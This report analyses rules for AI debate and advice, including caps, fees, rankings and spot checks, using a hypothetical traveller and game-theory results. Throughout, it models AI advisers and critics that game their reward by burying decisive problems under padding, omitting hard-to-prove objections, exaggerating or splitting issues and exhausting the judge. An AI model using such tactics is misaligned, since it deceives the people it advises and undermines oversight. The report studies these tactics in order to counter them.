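The fee on long document lists was partly meant to raise money. USPTO's *Setting and Adjusting Patent Fees During Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) says the new fees as a whole are meant to recover the office's costs. A fee can raise money without changing anyone's behaviour. If this one also discourages padding, the share of applications with more than 50 documents should fall below 13%, and lists should cluster just under 50, 100 and 200. Fewer documents in total would not by itself show that examiners were finding more of the ones that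 matter, because applicants might drop useful documents as well.

### Fees and bans for an AI adviser

A person who pays $200 loses money and a researcher who loses their reputation may lose work, and both can respond the same day. An AI adviser has neither money nor work to lose, so its developers have to turn the charge into a lower reward during training or tell the adviser to behave as if objections carried a penalty. If a court fined the company running the traveller's critic for every spurious objection, the critic would not change until someone at the company retrained it or changed its instructions. Changing the instructions is quicker, but the effect may not last if the reward still favours attacking, as Kenton and colleagues found.

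Developers can deduct points from an adviser without handling international payments or bank disputes. This removes Stenberg's practical objections to a fee, but not his worry about losing people with real findings. The critic that is sure one of 300 prices is wrong, but cannot tell which, is in a similar position to a researcher who can't afford the deposit.

Bans apply less directly to AI advisers. Reporters escaped them by opening new accounts, and a developer can start a new copy of a banned adviser just as easily. If developers instead correct the model that all the copies share, they correct every copy at once, whereas no ban on HackerOne could correct all human reporters at once.

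The motives also differ. Someone who sent curl a false report wanted money or credit and gained nothing from exhausting the team, but a critic that wins when the traveller rejects the plan can gain from exhausting her. Better AI tools turned curl's flood from mostly false reports into mostly accurate ones, because by then a report had to be accurate to be worth sending. Better tools would not have that effect on a critic whose reward depended on confusing its judge.

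Curl's sorting rule would fail for a related reason. Curl can safely send minor reports elsewhere because reporters hardly ever understate what they have found. An adviser aiming to get the traveller to take the trip would understate the passport problem, so the rule would sort it with minor objections such as the laundry prices.

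## Caps, charges and ranking compared

A cap or a charge, unlike curl's sorting rule, does not depend on how the adviser describes its objections. To compare the remedies, suppose the traveller receives twenty objections to the Bali trip and can check five. Two are decisive: her passport will arrive too late, and the airline has dropped her return flight. Six are valid but minor, such as the crowded beach. The other twelve are doubtful. Each has a 10% chance of being true and would be minor even if true.

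The list is hypothetical, and the calculations about it are illustrations made for this report. Unless stated otherwise, they assume the traveller recognises a decisive objection when she checks it. If she picks five of the twenty at random, she has a 45% chance of checking at least one of the two decisive objections. A remedy should raise that chance, but whether it does depends on what the adviser gains from the list.

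### Two arguments about five facts

In *Debates and Decisions* (2001), the economists Glazer and Rubinstein worked out how well a listener can decide under a very strict cap. The listener must choose between two options. Five equally important facts bear on the choice, and each supports one option, so the right option is the one that at least three facts support. Two debaters know all the facts, and each wants their own option to win whether or not it is right. They cannot lie, and they can present only facts that support their own side. The listener has time to hear two facts in total.

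The five facts have 32 possible combinations. Glazer and Rubinstein counted how many of these lead the listener to the wrong option. A listener who heard nothing and always chose the same option would be wrong in 16 of them.

Suppose first that only one debater speaks and wins by presenting any two supporting facts. The listener is then wrong in ten cases, because a debater with exactly two supporting facts wins when they should lose. A better rule puts facts 1, 2 and 3 in one group and facts 4 and 5 in another, and requires both facts to come from the same group. A debater with three supporting facts can always meet this requirement, since at least two of the three must share a group. A debater with only two can meet it in just four of the ten cases, so the listener is now wrong only in those four.

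If both debaters present one fact at the same time, the listener makes five mistakes on average under the best possible rule, because in ten cases the best play is unpredictable and the listener is wrong half the time. If one debater presents a fact and the other then replies with one, the listener makes three mistakes under the best rule.

| Fact the first debater presents | Replies that defeat it |
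|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Under this rule, the first debater wrongly wins when only facts 1 and 2, or only facts 3 and 4, are on their side. They wrongly lose when they have facts 1, 3 and 5, because the opponent can answer each of those with fact 2 or fact 4.

All these debates are capped at two facts, yet the number of mistakes ranges from three to ten. Much of the benefit comes from what the listener infers from a debater's choice. Fact 3 is as informative as fact 2, but it does not defeat fact 1. If the second debater replies to fact 1 with anything other than fact 2, the listener takes this as a sign that fact 2 supports the first debater.

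Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a rule that never goes wrong. One debater lists three facts as supporting their side, and the other wins only by showing that one of the three does not. The listener has to examine only the fact the opponent disputes. Like OpenAI's structured debates, this rule fails if the opponent cannot find the false claim.

### What a capped critic chooses to say

In the model all five facts matter equally, but in reality the fact about the traveller's passport matters far more than the one about the beach. A capped critic will choose the objections that raise its reward the most, and these may be the easiest to prove rather than the most important.

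Glazer and Rubinstein give some evidence that people find certain arguments more persuasive even when they are no more informative. They asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine a debate about whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent had shown that it had got worse in Bangkok, and the students could reply with an improvement in Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, although its closeness to Bangkok had no bearing on the question. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels. These were informal surveys, and Glazer and Rubinstein say the effect needs more research.

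Suppose the traveller's critic may raise only five objections and earns the same reward for each one she upholds. She upholds 95% of the valid minor objections, because a photograph is enough to confirm that the beach is crowded, but only 60% of the decisive ones, because passport schedules and airline notices are harder to follow. On average, she would uphold 4.75 objections if the critic raised five minor ones, but 4.05 if it raised both decisive objections and three minor ones. The critic therefore earns more by leaving out the decisive objections about the passport and the return flight. If it had submitted the full list and she had checked five objections at random, she would have had a 45% chance of checking at least one of those two.

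Rewarding the critic for the verdict helps if only a decisive objection can change the judge's mind. In that case, the critic has an 84% chance of winning if it lists both decisive objections. But if any four upheld objections would also make her reject the trip, the critic has a 98% chance of winning by listing five minor ones. She would then reject a bad plan for the wrong reasons, and might book a trip to a quieter beach without noticing that she still had no passport.

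### How a time limit made debaters talk faster

The unit of a cap also matters. American policy debate, a contest for school and college teams, limits the length of each speech but not the number of arguments in it. Debaters responded by "spreading", speaking very fast to fit in as many arguments as possible. *Spreading the sonic color line in American policy debate* (2021) cites measurements showing that average speeds in the finals of the National Debate Tournament rose from about 200 words a minute in 1968 to 270 in 1980 and around 300 in 1985. Glen Frappier, the debate director at Gonzaga University, which hosted the tournament in 2025, told The Spokesman-Review that debaters were probably speaking at 350.

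A college debate team's opening speeches last nine minutes each. That allows 1,800 words at 200 words a minute and 3,150 at 350, so faster speech fits 75% more text into the same time limit. Debaters lose credit for points they leave unanswered, so a team that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage.

Defenders of spreading say it teaches students to weigh arguments and decide which points to concede. That may justify it in a contest meant to train the speakers. But the traveller needs a debate that helps her judge the advice, and she gains nothing from an adviser that is good at overloading her.

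AI advisers could respond to a word limit by writing more densely. In the post *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), a former policy debater asks whether a limit on text would lead models to argue in a more efficient but "inhuman" language. David Africa, a former debating champion, replied that debaters speak quickly and misuse fashionable phrases because judges reward it. He said he had seen something similar in his own experiments with AI debate, but gave no figures.

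The post recommends another rule from policy debate, which forbids new arguments in the closing speeches. This would have stopped the critic in the July 2026 experiment from saving its attack for its final turn. In a comment, Ethan Elasky suggested a more flexible version that allows a late argument only if it answers something new. The judge would still have to decide what counts as new. Elasky also warned that competitive pressure has moved policy debate far from ordinary argument, and he thought it more useful as a guide to what can go wrong than as a model to copy.

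A critic can get around a cap on the number of objections by packing three complaints into one. The traveller can make only a limited number of checks, so a cap should count the separate claims she would have to check. Someone then has to count the claims in each objection.

### When an objection is worth filing

A charge makes the critic weigh each objection before sending it. Suppose an objection is valid with probability *p*, and the judge checks it with probability *q*. The critic pays a fee *c* to file it. If the judge checks the objection, the critic earns *R* if she upholds it and loses *F* if she rejects it. Assume for now that she upholds all valid objections and rejects all others. The critic's expected gain is

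*q*[*pR* − (1 − *p*)*F*] − *c*.

This is positive when

*p* > (*F* + *c*/*q*)/(*R* + *F*).

In another simple model original to this report, the reward is 10, the penalty is 2 and the fee is 1. If the judge checks every objection, the critic needs to be more than 25% sure of an objection to gain by raising it. If she checks only a quarter of them, the critic needs to be more than 50% sure, because it pays the fee every time but has fewer chances to earn the reward. A flat fee therefore becomes stricter as the judge's queue grows and she checks a smaller share of it.

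The charge removes the twelve doubtful objections from the traveller's list, since each has only a 10% chance of being true, and leaves the eight valid ones. If each valid objection belongs to a different critic, all eight critics will file, and five random checks will include at least one decisive objection 89% of the time. If one critic holds all eight, it will file only five, because a sixth would add another fee but not another check. If it picks the five at random, the traveller's chance of seeing a decisive objection is again 89%.

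Persson offers some theoretical support for this. In her model of competing advisers, a high enough cost of sending a message lets the consumer trust a proposal somewhat just because an adviser paid to send it. If the cost is too high, nobody sends anything, and if it is too low, advisers have no reason to invest in better proposals. Charges are therefore useful only within a certain range, which has to be found. Persson adds that a single adviser responsible for all the proposals would send only the good ones, much as the single critic here stops at five.

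But the flat charge is the same for a decisive objection and a valid minor one. A critic who is certain of an objection can expect to gain by filing it as long as the judge checks more than one objection in ten. If the judge can check five, many separate critics could therefore file almost fifty accurate complaints about beaches and laundry between them and still expect to gain. A charge of this size would not have protected the curl team from its flood of reports about real but harmless bugs.

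### A small chance of disaster

A flat charge can also silence an important warning. Suppose the critic believes there is a 20% chance that Bali's airport will be closed on the day the traveller arrives. She could check in six minutes and would want to. But 20% is below the 25% threshold, so the critic says nothing, even if it knows she would check.

The reward would have to be above 13 to bring this warning back if the traveller checked every objection, or above 28 if she checked a quarter of them. With a reward of 50 for a decisive objection and still 10 for a minor one, the critic will report a possible disaster that is more than about 6% likely if she checks everything, or about 12% likely if she checks a quarter. Higher rewards for serious objections could therefore cause a new flood of objections about unlikely disasters.

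The reward also has to depend on how serious the problem turns out to be when the judge checks it. If it depended on the critic's description, the critic would exaggerate and call the crowded beach a disaster. The judge would have to assess seriousness as well as truth, which takes more of her time.

The judge's mistakes weaken the charge further, because the critic decides whether to file an objection based on whether she will uphold it, not whether it is true. If she upheld 30% of false objections of a certain kind, the critic would profit from knowingly filing one whenever she was sure to check it. The charge would still deter clumsy false objections, but not the ones most likely to deceive her.

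Charges are also a weak defence against the burying that Persson describes. Suppose an adviser gains 100 if the traveller takes the trip, has to disclose one decisive problem, and pays 1 for every other item it adds. The traveller checks five items at random and cancels if she finds the problem. The adviser does best by adding 21 irrelevant items, which leaves her a 23% chance of finding the problem.

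The adviser would stop padding the list only if the fee rose to about 5.6 per item. If the critic were charged the same fee, it would need to be at least 63% sure of an objection before raising it, even if the traveller checked everything. A fee high enough to stop the padding would therefore suppress many honest warnings, unless the developers charged the two advisers differently.

### When a self-interested ranking is credible

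Ranking lets a critic raise many objections and still direct the judge to the important ones, but only if it is in the critic's interest to rank them honestly. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007), in *Comparative cheap talk*, analysed when an expert with a stake in the decision will rank honestly. "Cheap talk" is economists' term for statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener cannot verify.

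Their main example is a professor recommending students to an employer. The professor wants every student to get a job, so the employer has little reason to believe the professor's claim that any particular student is excellent. But the professor can't exaggerate everyone's position in a ranking, since moving one student up moves another down. If the professor also gains more when a good student is hired than when a weak one is, the ranking will be honest.

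Chakraborty and Harbaugh express the condition mathematically. Let *u*(*x*, *a*) be someone's payoff when an issue has value *x* and the decision-maker takes action *a* on it. For any two actions with *a* greater than *b*, the difference

*u*(*x*, *a*) − *u*(*x*, *b*)

must not fall as *x* rises. This condition, called supermodularity, means that taking the higher action is worth at least as much on a high-value issue as on a low-value one. If it holds for both the expert and the decision-maker, and the issues are otherwise alike, an honest ranking is an equilibrium. Neither side then gains by changing its behaviour alone.

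For the traveller, *x* is the importance of an objection and *a* is the attention she gives it. Suppose she will check only the top item, and the critic can put either the passport problem or the laundry prices there. If the critic gains 10 when she discovers the passport problem and 1 when she discovers the laundry prices, it will put the passport first, even though it would prefer that she think both problems are terrible.

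An adviser that wants the traveller to take the trip has the opposite incentive. It loses 10 if she checks the passport and 1 if she checks the laundry, so it puts the laundry first. Chakraborty and Harbaugh note that the ranking loses its credibility when the two sides' interests are opposed like this. She could read the list from the bottom, but an adviser that expected this would move the passport to the top, so she can learn nothing from the order once she sees through the tactic.

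A few years later, Chakraborty and Harbaugh showed in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* that an expert who wants the same decision whatever the facts can always make some credible comparison. The adviser selling the trip is such an expert, but a credible comparison need not rank the flaws honestly by importance. The adviser might tell her truthfully which of two hotels is better and still hide the passport problem.

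Favouritism can also distort rankings. A stock analyst who earns extra for promoting one share may rank it too high, and a critic working for one hotel might put complaints about a rival hotel first. Chakraborty and Harbaugh find that rankings remain informative when such biases are small, because the listener can allow for them, but often not when they are large.

Even an honest ranking doesn't show how serious the top item is. Chakraborty and Harbaugh give the example of an analyst whose ranking of many stocks shows how they compare with one another, but not whether the whole market is about to fall. Likewise, the worst of twenty trivial objections is still trivial, so the traveller should not reject the trip just because one objection is ranked first.

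### Why an expert prefers to rank vaguely

An expert may also prefer to leave out part of the ranking. Suppose the professor has three students, each equally likely to have any ability from 0 to 1, and the employer hires anyone with an expected ability above 0.6. Without a ranking, the employer expects 0.5 from each student and hires nobody. A full ranking raises the estimate for the best student to 0.75 but leaves the middle one at 0.5, so only the best gets a job. If the professor names the top two without saying which is better, the employer expects 0.625 from each and hires both.

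The traveller's critic could do the same by calling too many objections serious. Suppose she thinks an objection deserves a check only if it has at least a 20% chance of being decisive. The critic can group the two decisive objections with eight others, call all ten serious, and still meet her standard. If she then checks five of the ten at random, she has a 78% chance of finding at least one decisive objection. A complete and honest ranking would have led her to both in two checks, so she should ask for a full ranking instead of broad labels.

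Splitting a problem into small parts makes even a full ranking useless. Persson describes a landlord who splits the rent into separate fees for maintenance, parking and laundry, so that a tenant who studies only a few of them learns little about the total. If the trip were $900 over budget, the adviser could present this as thirty extra charges of $30, none of them decisive. The traveller could demand a total price, but she could not add up thirty small inconveniences in the same way.

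### Spot checks at the bottom of the list

If an adviser ranks the objections about the passport and the return flight last, a traveller who checks only the top five will miss both. If she checks the top three and two chosen at random from the remaining seventeen, she has a 23% chance of finding at least one of them. She loses nothing by doing this when the ranking is honest, because both decisive objections are then in the top three.

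Five random checks would have given her a better chance (45%) against this adviser, but they would have made no use of an honest adviser's ranking. She has to choose a method without knowing whether her adviser is honest.

A penalty for being caught would add some deterrence. Suppose that burying the two problems earns the adviser 100 if she misses them, and that an honest ranking earns it nothing because she cancels the trip. With a 23% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed about 339 to make burying unprofitable. With only one decisive problem, the chance of detection would fall to 12% and the penalty would have to exceed 750. A penalty this large would also punish an adviser that had honestly misjudged the order.

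Spot checks work better in training, where developers see many lists from the same model. If an adviser buried two decisive problems in each of ten lists, spot checks would have a 92% chance of catching it at least once. That may not help the traveller with her own trip, but it could keep the model from being released to her.

### Combining the remedies

The next table gives the traveller's chance of checking at least one decisive objection. The first two columns of figures are for a single critic that knows which of its objections are valid. In the first, the critic earns more for a decisive objection than for any other. In the second, it earns the same for any valid objection and chooses among the eight at random. The last column is for an adviser that gains 100 from the trip and wants to hide both decisive problems, but must disclose them unless a cap gives it an excuse to leave them out.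 The fee is 1 per item, and the critic's rewards and penalty are otherwise as before.

| Rule | Critic gains most from decisive objections | Critic gains equally from any valid objection | Adviser tries to bury |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 sent, five random checks | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Cap of five | 100% | 89% | 0% |
| Fee, up to five random checks | 100% | 89% | 45% |
| Ranking, top five checked | 100% | 89% | 0% |
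| Ranking, top three and two random checks | 100% | 72% | 23% |
| Fee and ranking, top three and two random checks | 100% | 89% | 23% |

When the critic already aims to help the traveller find the decisive objections, any one of the remedies is enough. Combining them adds nothing in this example, but in practice it might protect her from a critic that misjudges its own objections.

When a critic doesn't care which valid objection the judge upholds, a fee works well with spot checks. Without the fee, her two random checks often fall on doubtful objections, and her chance drops to 72%. The fee removes those objections and brings her chance back to 89%.

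These figures assume that decisive objections are as easy to uphold as minor ones. If the judge upholds 60% of the decisive objections and 95% of the minor ones, a critic with equal rewards for both will prefer the minor ones. Under a cap or a fee, it will then leave out both decisive objections, and under ranking it will place them below the six minor ones. Only the spot checks on a full list would still give her a chance of finding a decisive one, again 23%. Raising the reward for decisive objections is the more direct solution. With a penalty of 2 for a rejected objection, any reward above 17 would make the critic include both decisive ones.

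None of the rules does better than random checking when the adviser wants to bury the problems. A rule could require the adviser to list every decisive problem and allow at most three other items. The traveller could then check the whole list, but she would need some way to discover an omission. It would be simpler to let the critic read the adviser's twenty items and choose five for her to check. If the critic recognises the two decisive problems and gains when she finds them, she will see both. This applies the logic of Glazer and Rubinstein's faultless rule, in which one side makes the claims and the other chooses what to examine.

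A cap could also let the critic pay to exceed it. For example, the critic might raise five objections free and pay 5 for each additional one. If the traveller could make time for a sixth check, the critic would need to be more than 58% sure of an ordinary objection, but only about 13% sure of one that would earn 50. The Patent Office's fee has a similar free allowance.

### Who should set the limits

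The limits should come from the judge or someone acting for her, because the advisers are poorly placed to set them. A proposer with something to hide would want a tight cap on the critic and a loose one on its own disclosures. Persson's competing advisers have no reason to limit how much they say. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's professor prefers a vague ranking, while the employer always does at least as well with a complete one.

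The traveller can set the number of checks, because she knows when the fares expire. She is less able to set rewards and penalties, which take effect during training, before she plans her trip. Developers choose those, and a company that earns a commission on each trip might choose penalties that discourage criticism. An outside evaluator could test the settings on plans with known flaws and measure how often people find the decisive ones. The test should also include sound plans, or it would favour settings that make people reject every plan.

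The rules have to be simple enough for a person to apply. Glazer and Rubinstein note that nobody seems to use anything like their best rule in real debates, and suspect that this is because people state rules in ordinary language. Suppose the five facts are about Bangkok, Manila, Cairo, Brussels and Mexico City, and the listener can only tell Far Eastern cities from the others. The best rule for a debate with a reply then requires the second debater to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with another from outside the Far East. That rule leads to seven mistakes. Letting only one debater speak, and requiring two cities from the same group, leads to four. A reply improved the listener's decisions only when she could follow the more complicated rule.

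The advisers also need to know the limits before they start. If the traveller announced a cap of five after receiving twenty objections, the critic could not have chosen its best ones, and she would again have to pick which to check at random. But she may learn during the debate that the stakes are higher than she thought, so she could keep one of her five checks in reserve and let the critic use it for a problem discovered late, at the risk that the critic will always find such a problem.
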